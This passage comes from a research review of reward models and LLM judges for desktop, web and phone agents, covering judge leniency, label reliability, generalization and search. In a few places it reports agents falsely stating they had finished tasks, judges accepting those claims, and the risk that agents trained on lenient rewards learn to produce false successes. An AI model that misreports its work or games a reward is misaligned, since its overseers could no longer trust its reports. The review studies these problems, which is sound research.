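CUARewardBench covers ten categories of desktop tasks from OSWorld, with attempts by seven agents. Its results show that a judge's verdicts depend on how the prompt is worded. When prompted to look for redundant steps and the first error, GLM-4.5V, the best of the seven judges, had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 77.0%. With a simpler prompt, its precision fell to 76.8% and its recall rose to 92.8%. It wrongly rejected 10 attempts instead of 32, but wrongly accepted 39 instead of 22.

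The same project sorted 53 of the judge's errors under the stricter prompt by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 36% | The judge saw that the decimal separator was correctly set, then reversed its verdict |
| Misread screen | 30% | It missed that a strikethrough stopped a few characters short of the end of the line |
| Misread action | 17% | It overlooked a click on "OK" and failed the attempt |
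| Missing knowledge | 15% | It accepted magnifying the whole screen when the task was to enlarge the text |
| Evidence not on screen | 2% | No screenshot showed the size of a compressed image |

Only one of the 53 errors came from missing evidence, so a better judge could in principle have avoided nearly all of them. Missing evidence would probably cause a larger share of errors in longer attempts or in tasks that change files in the background.

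Developers can raise precision by discarding the attempts on which judges disagree. *CUARewardBench* combined three pairings of model and prompt and gave a verdict only when all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejections were right, but the combination gave no verdict on about a third of the attempts. It also accepted about 7% of the failures, so if only 10% of attempts succeeded, its precision would be about 48%.

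### Leniency towards false successes

In OSReward, Sun and colleagues ran 27 prompted judges on the same attempts with the same prompt. Most were lenient, accepting most successes but also many failures. The table shows four of these judges and OS-Shepherd, a reward model the team trained. The last two columns cover OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 difficult attempts.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset |
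|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

Qwen3-VL 30B caught 3 of the 198 failures in the hard subset, so it accepted nearly everything.

Sun and colleagues then classified every wrong verdict. Two thirds of the errors were acceptances of unfinished work, and wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. They conclude that accepting unfinished work is every judge's most common error, but their figures include exceptions. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was barely lenient, with wrong verdicts on 9% of successes and 11% of failures.

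Leniency is mostly a problem with the cheaper judges, which are also the ones developers can afford to use for training agents. A modest reinforcement-learning run takes 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Training the judge itself can correct much of the leniency. It raised the share of failures caught by the model behind OS-Shepherd 9B from 59.9% to 86.0%, although the trained model also accepted fewer successes.

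Lù and colleagues describe several failed trajectories that GPT-4o, used as a judge, labeled successful. In one, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then stated that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated the claim. In a third, the agent opened the second product in the first row of a page instead of the second row, but described it as the item in the second row, and the judge again agreed.

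In all three cases, the judge's explanation matches what the agent wrote or intended and contradicts what happened. This fits Sun and colleagues' view that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's account. In their tests, removing the written history of actions and reasoning changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge did.

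This is good evidence that the verdicts depend more on the text than on the screen. It is weaker evidence that the agent's claims mislead the judge, because the text also records the agent's actions, which are legitimate evidence of what it did. If the agents' statements had mainly misled the judges, removing only the reasoning should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly. That average could still combine a gain on failures with a loss on successes. A cleaner test would change only the closing claim. Li did this for software patches and found no detectable difference.

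Judges make more mistakes on longer attempts. On OSWorld, where checkers supplied the labels, eight judges were right 76% of the time on shorter attempts and 57% on attempts of more than 16 steps. The share of failed attempts they accepted as successes rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which Sun and colleagues think are often not enough to confirm that a long task is complete.

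Other results show that a judge's leniency depends on its setup. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 attempts from AgentRewardBench and found them conservative, with precision between 77% and 89% but recall between 35% and 65%. These judges saw no screenshots and only shortened versions of the final page and the agent's reasoning, so they may have rejected many successes for lack of evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that its verifier accepted almost no failures, while two earlier methods accepted at least 22% and 45% of failures. Giving the earlier methods the same underlying model helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the verifier's design.

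Leniency matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because an agent that earns rewards for false successes can learn to produce more of them.

### How reliable the human labels are

People disagree about these attempts too. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators gave the same verdict on 89.3% of the attempts they both labeled, which all came from one agent on WebArena. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement on its 931 phone attempts. In OSReward, three people labeled each attempt independently, and pairs of them agreed 83.3% of the time.

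If annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 83.3% agreement means each is wrong about 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed with the final labels on 10.3% of attempts, so it may be about as reliable as a single careful annotator. Judges that score within a point or two of each other also can't be ranked confidently. The top three in OSReward, for example, differ by 0.2 points, or two attempts.

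Sun and colleagues had two senior reviewers examine each of the 282 disputed attempts together and decide the label, rather than use a majority vote. The team also discarded 109 of the original 1,128 attempts for quality problems. Removing them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier than practice, where a reward model has to score unclear attempts too.

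Some labels are still wrong even after this much review. When the team re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset, 18 (4.8%) had the wrong label. For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues had one annotator check every label twice, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for suspicious ones. Two annotators reviewed the 51 labels that Codex flagged, corrected 12 and discarded 7 that they could not agree on.

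The projects also define success differently. Suppose an agent buys the right speakers but also signs the user up for a paid membership. CUARewardBench counts a harmful side effect as a failure, whereas AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success. OSReward counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent gave it from memory without confirming it in the software, a rule neither of the others mentions. A reward model that judged every attempt correctly by the definition it was trained on would still lose points on a test that uses a different one.

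Judges are particularly bad at detecting side effects. In AgentRewardBench, at most about 14% of any judge's flags for possible side effects were correct. A purchase that meets the request could therefore earn a full reward even if it also signs the user up for an unwanted membership.

Labels from checkers are less reliable than labels from people. The AgentRewardBench experts identified 295 successes, but the checkers accepted only about 165 of them. A judge that accepted exactly those 295 would therefore have a measured precision of only 56% if the checkers were the standard. Checkers' rejection of real successes may also explain some of the apparent leniency on OSWorld. When Wan and colleagues compared a judge with checkers, human review favoured the judge in 48 of the 71 disagreements.

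### What selecting hard cases does to the scores

Sun and colleagues built OSReward-Hard mostly from attempts on which their annotators had disagreed, and raised the share of failures to 70%. Every judge's accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points. The judges averaged 52%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7%, the same as a judge that rejected every attempt.

Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with a judge that rejects every attempt makes the model look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized about 70% of the successes and about 70% of the failures, while a judge that rejects everything recognizes no successes. However, the model's precision fell from 86% on the full set to 50%. By calculation, the larger share of failures explains about 14 points of that drop, and the difficulty of the attempts explains the other 22.

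To find hard cases for CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues ran SeekJudge with the large models that had also produced its training data, and kept the attempts for which it was confident of neither success nor failure. This removed the easy cases, but also any that these models confidently misjudged, and those errors may be the most dangerous in training. The selection doesn't seem to have favoured SeekJudge, though. The trained version led CUAJudge by 5.7 points of F1 on CUAStepBench and by 14.0 on AgentRewardBench, whose cases the team had not selected.

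An expert who had taken no part in the labeling judged all 278 attempts from the same instructions, screenshots and actions that the judges received:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9 |
| SeekJudge with large models | 64.0% | 90.3% | 74.9 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5 |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | 74.2% | 63.4% | 68.4 |
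| Accepting everything | 52.2% | 100% | 68.6 |

The expert disagreed with the final labels on 53 attempts, so even a skilled person with the same evidence falls well short of a perfect score. Codex had higher precision than the expert, but it had helped find the labels that the annotators corrected, which may have raised its score slightly.

F1 is a poor guide for choosing a reward model because it gives no credit for correct rejections. In the last row, which is calculated from the set's success rate, accepting every trajectory scores as well as CUAJudge and OS-Shepherd. Those two would be far better filters for training data, since about three quarters of the trajectories they accept are good.

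CUARewardBench excludes tasks that no agent solved and tasks that at least eight of the ten agent configurations solved. Its 25-step limit also excludes the long attempts on which judges do worst.

Selected test sets like these are useful for comparing judges, but they can't predict a reward model's precision in use, which depends on the developer's own agent and tasks. A developer can estimate that precision by labeling a random sample of the attempts the reward model accepts. With 100 labels, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring recall also requires a sample of the rejected attempts, and both samples go out of date as training changes how often the agent succeeds.

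## How well the rewards judge unseen websites, software and tasks

A reward model is most useful on tasks that differ from its training data, and they can differ in four ways. Suppose a model was trained on purchases in one online shop. The instruction may be new, such as a request for headphones in the same shop. The purchase may be on another shop's website, where the specifications and the order confirmation look different. The platform may change, for example from a desktop browser to a phone. Or a different agent may handle the same requests in the same shop and make mistakes that the first agent never made.

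Papers use the word "unseen" for all four. Most tests change several things at once, and some change only the instruction.

### From Chrome to office software

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called the World State Model on a single application, the Chrome browser. Two agents, UI-TARS and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld. GPT-4o captioned the screens and judged each attempt, and the team kept the 860 judgments that agreed with OSWorld's checkers. The team then trained a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters to reproduce these judgments and 1,000 descriptions of how a screen changed after an action. The labels come from a prompted judge and checkers rather than from demonstrations.

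The table shows the precision of the trained model, its untrained base and GPT-4o:

| Judge | Screens read | AgentRewardBench | All feasible OSWorld tasks | Professional and office software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Last | 68.1% | 46.3% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | All | 72.1% | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| Untrained base | Last | 64.1% | 37.3% | 31.8% |
| Untrained base | All | 25.4% | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| World State Model | All | 71.6% | 73.9% | 69.3% |

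The last column is the cleanest test of new software, because the full OSWorld set includes the Chrome tasks used in training. The platform and the two agents are the same as in training. AgentRewardBench also uses browser tasks, but its websites and agents differ from those used in training.

The World State Model came within about a point of GPT-4o on all three sets, which is impressive for a model trained on 860 examples from one application. Its advantage over the untrained base is harder to interpret. With all screens, the base's precision on AgentRewardBench was slightly below the 27% that accepting every attempt would have given. SEAgent attributes this to too little pretraining on long series of detailed screenshots. Some of what the model learned from Chrome may therefore be how to handle long inputs, which would help with any software.

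The trained model scored 7.5 points higher on AgentRewardBench and 37.5 points higher on professional and office software than the base model, which was given only the last screen. GPT-4o gained 30 points on that software just from being given all the screens, so the extra screens probably explain much of the trained model's gain too.

High precision can also come with low recall. The paper reports precision and the share of rejections that were right, which together imply a rough figure for recall. On professional and office software, when the untrained base model was given all screens, 23.5% of the attempts it accepted and 24.0% of those it rejected were successes, so about 24% of all attempts must have succeeded. At that success rate, the World State Model accepted only about a third of the successes, and GPT-4o about half. These estimates assume that the judges gave a readable verdict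 on every attempt. As a check, the same calculation gives the World State Model a recall of 76% on AgentRewardBench, close to the 72.2% that Wan and colleagues list.

The low recall is probably not just a result of training on Chrome, because GPT-4o's recall was also much lower on this software than over all the OSWorld tasks, where it was about 80%. Low recall matters less for filtering than for reinforcement learning, where an agent would get no credit for most of its correct work.

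### ExeVRM on familiar platforms

ExeVRM, the video model that Song and colleagues trained largely on demonstrations, correctly classified 84.7% of its test trajectories and accepted 87.7% of the successful ones. The test covers Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Part of the test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted |
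|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | 82.5% | 85.9% | 77.7% | 13% |
| Ubuntu, people | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 16% |
| macOS and Windows, people | 89.0% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 16% |
| Android | 83.5% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 28% |
| All | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 18% |

The training data covered all four platforms. Song and colleagues drew both the training data and the held-out test trajectories from ExeVR-53k. They do not report excluding any application, platform or agent from training. The training collection includes recordings from about 12,000 Windows tasks, 5,000 macOS tasks and 5,000 Ubuntu tasks.

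Song and colleagues set aside 200 distinct pairs of task and trajectory each for the human recordings and Android, so most of those instructions were probably new to the model. The 200 Ubuntu agent trajectories, however, are attempts at just ten OSWorld tasks, and they don't say whether they removed the collection's other attempts at those tasks from the training data. If they didn't, the model was trained on both successful and failed attempts at the same instructions.

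The Android result suggests that performance depends on the platform even when the training data includes it. Training raised recall on Android from 48% to 95%, but also raised the share of failures accepted from about 19% to 28%. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter ExeVRM accepted about 46% of failures. Android recordings make up at most 7,000 of the 53,000 training trajectories, so the model may have had too few Android failures to learn from. Song and colleagues could use their existing data to test how the model handles a new platform, by training a version without Android and evaluating it on the Android trajectories.

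### Tuning the reward model or the agent

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, argue that tuning a reward model carries over to new tasks better than tuning the agent itself. They trained on three text environments (WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld) and tested on these and six held-out ones: BabyAI, the Jericho text adventures, PDDL planning puzzles, a maze, and two sets of tool-use tasks.

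They built the reward in three ways. The explicit version starts by having an agent explore many branches of each training task. Each state *s* gets a value V(s), an estimate of the final score that the agent reaches from there, and the reward model learns to predict it by minimizing

(V̂(s) − V(s))²

where V̂ is its prediction. The implicit version trains a language model on whole attempts and their final scores, then derives a reward for each action:

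r(s, a) = β log [π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

π_θ is the probability that the trained model gives the action, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β sets the scale. The reward is high if training made the action more likely. The third version is a prompted judge with no training. Both trained versions learn from scores that the environment provides, so they are related to rewards learned from demonstrations but distinct from them. Expert trajectories were used only to train the agent that explored.

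The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent making one greedy attempt with the same agent using each reward to choose among five attempts:

| Environment | One attempt | Explicit | Implicit | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (held in) | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld (held in) | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| ScienceWorld (held in) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
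| Jericho | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

The explicit reward transferred well, with an average gain of 9.7 points on the six held-out environments, compared with 7.6 on the three it was trained on. Without the maze environment, the average gain on the other five held-out environments is 6.0 points. There were probably only 25 mazes, since every maze score is a multiple of 4%. On PDDL, all three rewards did worse than a single greedy attempt, perhaps because the sampled attempts were poor to begin with.

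The implicit reward gained only 2.3 points on the held-out environments, slightly less than the prompted judge's 2.8, so training on outcomes did not guarantee better judgement on new tasks. The explicit reward may do better because it makes estimates for intermediate states, although the explicit and implicit versions also differ in their training data.

The comparison with tuning the agent looks dramatic. Xia and colleagues tuned each kind of model on one of the three training environments at a time and measured the change in score on all three:

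| What they tuned | Average change, same environment | Average change, other two |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | +20.3 | −33.0 |
| The reward model | +10.2 | +4.1 |

Tuning the agent on one environment worsened its performance on the others in all six cases. Tuning the reward model improved performance elsewhere in four cases, although one of those gains was only 0.04 points. The claim holds in this experiment, but the gap between −33.0 for the agent and +4.1 for the reward model overstates how much better the reward model judges new tasks. A reward model only chooses among the agent's attempts and leaves its abilities intact, so even random choices would usually do limited harm, whereas tuning can make an agent issue commands from the wrong environment. The modest 4.1-point gain and the results on the six held-out environments are better evidence of transfer.

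A test with altered commands has the same limitation. Xia and colleagues reworded or reformatted parts of the ALFWorld instructions, for example by replacing "go to" with "move to". The success rate of AgentGym, an agent tuned on ALFWorld and other tasks, fell from 61.9% to between 29.1% and 49.2%. With AgentRM, the success rate stayed between 48.5% and 54.5%. This shows that an agent not tuned on ALFWorld handles new wording better, but the reward model may have contributed little.

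Tuning the agent can still work better when the target task is in the training data. AgentGym scored 68.5 on WebShop and 76.9 on ALFWorld, higher than the agent guided by the explicit reward, even though that agent had five attempts. Developers can also combine the methods. The explicit reward added 9.5 to 23.2 points in each of the three training environments when used with an agent already tuned on all of them.

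When Xia and colleagues removed the observations and the agent's reasoning from the reward model's input, the overall score fell by only 3.2 points, and they conclude that the reward relies mainly on actions. But the average drop was 2.0 points on the training environments and 9.5 on the others (4.1 without the mazes). The model can apparently recognize good actions on familiar tasks without seeing their effects, but it seems to need the observations and reasoning on new ones.

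The transfer to mathematics was also limited. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 81.1 with a single answer to 79.1 when AgentRM chose among five. On harder problems, it rose from 48.4 to 49.2. Xia and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model has learned general reasoning, but choosing at random could produce similar scores.

### Benchmarks built by other teams

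OS-Shepherd has had the broadest test on outside benchmarks. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the checkers in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, none of which supplied tasks or trajectories for its training data. On all three benchmarks, it agreed with the checkers more often than any general open model tested, including one with about 44 times as many parameters. On WebArena, its agreement was close to that of the strongest commercial judges.

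Agreement depended more on the platform than on the judge. The best judges reached nearly 90% agreement on phones and came within about 6 points of that on websites, but their agreement was much lower on desktops. Some of the disagreement must come from checker errors.

Training raised the smaller model's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures judged correctly, from 79.4% to 86.3% on OSReward, Sun and colleagues' own benchmark. On outside benchmarks, they describe balanced accuracy as roughly flat, with the model catching more failures but recognizing somewhat fewer successes. There, training mainly made the model stricter, which resembles raising its threshold for success more than improving its ability to tell good work from bad. The added strictness is still valuable for training agents, given how lenient the untrained model was.

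Wan and colleagues independently tested the 9-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd on CUAStepBench, which covers 177 applications. The precision and recall they report imply a balanced accuracy of about 70%, far below its 86.3% on OSReward but above its 61.9% on OSReward's hard subset. CUAStepBench also consists of hard cases, so there is no clear sign that unfamiliar software lowered accuracy further.

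Wan and colleagues trained SeekJudge's 9-billion-parameter model on trajectories from 10,905 tasks, none of which appear in OSWorld or in the reward benchmarks they used. But they used labels from those benchmarks to fit the final step, which combines the model's ratings into one score. When they judged each trajectory with a fit that excluded it, F1 changed little, so memorized labels are unlikely to explain the results. This check is weaker evidence that the same threshold would suit a benchmark that contributed no labels to the fit.

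SeekJudge's training tasks cover websites, three desktop systems and Android, while the World State Model learned from 43 tasks in Chrome. On AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 76.6 and the World State Model 71.7. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the data, but the small gap suggests that a model trained on a narrow set of tasks can judge new websites fairly well if its training labels are good.

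### New agents and agents trained on the reward

The five reward models cover the four kinds of change very unevenly:

| Reward model | Main source of labels | New instructions | New sites or applications | New platform | New agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World State Model | GPT-4o, filtered by checkers | Yes | Yes | No | Only on AgentRewardBench |
| ExeVRM | Demonstrations, false instructions and checkers | Mostly | Not tested separately | No | Not tested separately |
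| AgentRM | Environment scores | Yes | Yes, in text | Tool use comes closest | Yes |
| OS-Shepherd | Agreement among prompted judges | Yes | Not tested separately | No | Not tested separately |
| SeekJudge | Larger models, with benchmark labels in the final fit | Yes | Not tested separately | No | Not tested separately |

The reward models have been well tested on new instructions, and there is decent evidence on how well they judge new websites and applications. None of the five projects held out a whole graphical platform for testing. The best evidence on new software comes from models that learned from checkers or environment scores. ExeVRM, the only one of the five trained largely on demonstrations, has mainly been shown to judge new recordings from familiar sources. ARMAP was tested on unseen tasks, but only in the simulators that supplied its training data.

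AgentRM provides the clearest test of a learned reward on new agents. Xia and colleagues trained its explicit reward on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent, then used it to choose among attempts by a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent. The larger agent gained 19.1 points on average in the training environments and 8.1 in the held-out ones. AgentGen, a weaker agent, gained 4.3 points in the held-out environments but lost 3.3 on ScienceWorld.

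Web-Shepherd's accuracy dropped far more when the proposed actions came from other sources than when the websites were new. Apparently, a change in the errors in the actions can reduce accuracy more than a change in the website.

Training an agent on the reward systematically changes the errors it makes, and a test on a fixed set of agents can't reproduce that change. Suppose an agent fails in ten equally common ways and the reward model detects nine of them, so it accepts 10% of the failures. Reinforcement learning then teaches the agent to avoid those nine. If the tenth remains, the reward model accepts every remaining failure, even though it hasn't changed.

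The published accuracy figures give little evidence of how well a reward model judges agents that have been trained on it. In SEAgent, Sun and colleagues used the World State Model to train UI-TARS over three rounds, but they measured the reward model's precision on attempts by the original UI-TARS and Gemini. Neither of the additional agents in the AgentRM experiment had been trained on its reward. Xia and colleagues tested a mild form of optimizing against a reward by increasing the number of attempts it chose from on PDDL to as many as 128. The explicit reward's choices kept improving, while the implicit reward's eventually got worse. Li found that judges accept more of the failed patches from better agents, which suggests that a reward could become less reliable as the agent trained on it improves, but Li did not test this.

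A direct test would use human labels for attempts from several stages of an agent's training and measure the share of failures that the reward model accepts at each stage. Precision alone could miss a rise in that share. Suppose recall stays at 85% while the agent's success rate rises from 30% to 80% and the share of failures accepted rises from 10% to 50%. Precision would still improve from 78% to 87%.

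## Using the reward to choose among attempts and guide search

Developers can use a reward model without training the agent. The agent makes several attempts or proposes several actions, and the reward model selects which to keep. This works even with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, which was one reason Chen and colleagues built ARMAP.

### Best-of-N, retrying and tree search

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N independent attempts. The reward model scores only finished attempts, so it can't correct one that goes wrong early.

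With Reflexion, the agent reviews each failed attempt and tries again until one scores above a threshold. Pairwise training doesn't supply this threshold. A failed attempt that scores above it also ends the process. When none of the ten permitted trials passed, Chen and colleagues kept the last attempt on WebShop but the first on ScienceWorld. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a newer system that retries once and keeps the higher-scoring attempt.

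Monte Carlo tree search lets attempts share their early steps. Each node of the tree is a state, such as a page of search results, and each branch is an action. The search picks a promising node, tries new actions from it, estimates how well they turn out, and updates the values of the nodes along the path. Xia and colleagues, who used this kind of search to produce training data, pick the node with the highest

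V(s) + c √(log N(parent) / (1 + N(s)))

V(s) is the value found so far from state *s*, N counts visits, and *c* sets how much the search favours less-visited branches. Suppose the search has opened one speaker listing five times and another once, and their values are 0.6 and 0.5. With *c* at 0.5, they score 0.87 and 0.97, so the search tries the second listing next.

ARMAP sets an action's value to the highest predicted reward found after taking it, whereas Xia's team averages the results. The maximum suits a search for one good trajectory, but a single overrated purchase keeps the value of its whole branch high however many poor attempts follow, while those attempts would lower an average.

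### ARMAP's results by agent and environment

Chen and colleagues allowed ten trajectories per task on WebShop and ScienceWorld and 100 on the Game of 24. The ScienceWorld cells give scores on seen and unseen tasks.

| Agent | Environment | Greedy | Reflexion | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | WebShop | 50.4 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| | ScienceWorld | 57.2 / 55.1 | 59.0 / 56.7 | 57.3 / 57.0 | 58.2 / 55.9 |
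| | Game of 24 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B | WebShop | 57.7 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| | ScienceWorld | 29.9 / 23.8 | 31.2 / 28.0 | 35.7 / 28.1 | 32.5 / 24.9 |
| | Game of 24 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | WebShop | 37.2 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| | ScienceWorld | 21.1 / 19.6 | 21.7 / 19.7 | 24.5 / 21.2 | 30.0 / 23.4 |
| | Game of 24 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Phi 3.8B | WebShop | 42.4 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
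| | ScienceWorld | 9.5 / 6.5 | 9.6 / 7.2 | 20.0 / 17.0 | 28.3 / 24.3 |
| | Game of 24 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The Llama 70B agent's WebShop score rose substantially, from 50.4 to 66.8, although this score measures how well the purchase matches the request, not the share of tasks completed. On ScienceWorld's seen tasks, the same agent gained almost nothing from best-of-N. Its sampled attempts averaged 53.9, so the reward model chose better than chance, but this only made up for the sampled attempts being worse than the greedy one. Adding the greedy attempt to the candidates might have helped with little extra computation.

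The reward generalized well to unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Averaged over the four agents, best-of-N added 5.0 points on seen tasks and 4.6 on unseen ones. Tree search added 7.8 and 5.9, mostly because the Phi agent improved so much.

These results depend on the agents tested, which were four open models released in 2024, several with very low starting scores. With GPT-4o on ALFWorld, choosing among five attempts raised the success rate from 82% to 84% on one set of tasks and from 90% to 95% on another. Selection can still help stronger agents, though. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout chose among attempts at command-line tasks, and 90.2% of its choices succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, 84.3% succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 81.8% of the tasks in a single attempt. Scout learned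 from annotated failures rather than from demonstrations alone.

Selection also lets developers change the goal without retraining. Chen's team subtracted the product's price from the reward when choosing among the Llama 70B agent's purchases. This lowered the average price from $102.20 to $65.50 and the WebShop score from 62.0 to 57.5. Because a pairwise reward has no fixed unit, developers must find a suitable weight for such a penalty by experiment.

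### A prompted judge and a trained policy

ARMAP's trained reward beat a prompted 70-billion-parameter judge by at most 4 points when each guided the Phi agent on ScienceWorld. Switching from best-of-N to tree search added 8.3 points with the trained reward and 10.5 with the prompted judge, so the search method mattered more than the scorer. Prompted judges have improved since then. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that using an untrained judge to choose among attempts by comparing them in pairs gave better results than single attempts on four benchmarks of coding, robotics and medical tasks.

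Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on the successful half of ARMAP's ScienceWorld data, using the same 3-billion-parameter model as for their reward. The policy scored 18.6, while the Phi agent scored 20.0 with best-of-N and 28.3 with tree search. They conclude that a policy is harder to learn than a reward. But the comparison is uneven, because the reward model chose among up to ten attempts by a different agent, while the policy apparently made one. The policy came within 1.4 points of best-of-N with much less computation at run time. A fairer test would also let the reward model choose among several attempts by the trained policy.

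Xia and colleagues combined a tuned agent with a reward model, and also tried beam search, which applies the reward at every step. Each step samples five next actions for each of the five best partial attempts, scores the 25 results and keeps the top five. On ScienceWorld, the tuned agent scored 66.6 without the reward model, 76.1 when the reward was used to select the best of five finished attempts (best-of-5), and 82.6 with beam search. With an untuned agent, beam search beat best-of-5 by an average of only 1.8 points across nine environments. Beam search needs many copies of the environment in different states, which is easy in a text simulator but usually impossible on a live website.

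### Actions that a search cannot undo

Best-of-N is risky on a real shopping site because every attempt could place an order. Tree search can compare listings safely, but the agent must still decide whether to click "Buy Now" before seeing the result.

Even reversible steps take work to undo. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) returned to earlier pages by resetting the website and replaying the actions that led there, because a browser's back button could lose the scroll position or text typed into a form. GPT-4o scored each state and was prompted 20 times to judge whether the agent had succeeded, was on its way or had failed. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search and 37.0% with it. Choosing among whole attempts with the same scorer levelled off at about 30%. Using the benchmark's true reward in the search gave 43.5%,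 so a better scorer could have added up to 6.5 points. The search could use up to 20 times as many model calls as the agent alone, and the team notes that it would need restrictions on actions such as placing an order.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) builds such restrictions into the search. Before the agent acts, the system flags actions that might change stored data, such as pressing a "Submit" button. Afterwards, it checks the browser's network traffic to see whether the data changed. If the data changed, the system discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one. Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed data. To return to an earlier page, the system replays the steps in a second browser tab and abandons the attempt if the page no longer matches its record.

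Their GPT-4o agent completed 85 of 155 tasks when it chose among several actions without going back. Adding ordinary tree search reduced this to 80, and the full system completed 93. Four of the five tasks lost to ordinary tree search were on a forum site, where posts and votes change stored data. Handling irreversible actions separately recovered those four, but the agent then lost four on a read-only map site. The biggest improvement, 11 tasks, came with rules that try safe actions first and postpone irreversible ones. Most of these changes are small enough that chance could partly explain them.

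### Web-Shepherd's search result

Kim and colleagues avoid undoing by scoring actions before the agent performs them. The agent proposes five actions, Web-Shepherd scores each, and the agent performs the best one. They call this a tree search, although the agent never goes back to try another branch. The tests used WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks:

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
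|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 39.39% |

Using Web-Shepherd as the scorer gave a result of 34.55%, which is 10.3 points, or 17 tasks, better than using GPT-4o-mini with a checklist and 10.9 points better than using no scorer. The paper's headline claim wrongly presents the 10.9 points as the gain over GPT-4o-mini. It also puts Web-Shepherd at a tenth of the cost, but that comparison, $4.67 against $43.57 per thousand evaluations, uses the smaller Web-Shepherd, which reached 32.12%.

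Even the saving over the smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, seems overstated. At its original list price of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, the reported token counts would cost $13.37. The paper's cost table lists that figure next to Gemini 1.5 Pro, so two entries may be mixed up. If so, the saving would be closer to threefold, which is still useful because Web-Shepherd also guides the agent better.

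Web-Shepherd guided the search better when it was trained with four rejected actions for each expert action instead of one, which raised the GPT-4o-mini agent's score from 24.85% to 32.12%.

Scoring each step is risky because the agent immediately performs the highest-scoring action, as He and colleagues point out. In the table, the GPT-4o agent did worse with GPT-4o-mini as its scorer than with no scorer. A strong scorer can help a lot. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose among actions proposed by a 9-billion-parameter command-line agent, which completed 64.63% of tasks with four proposals per step and 68.03% with eight. But a scorer much stronger than the agent may be able to do the task itself, so a small reward model would probably help less.

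### How selection finds errors

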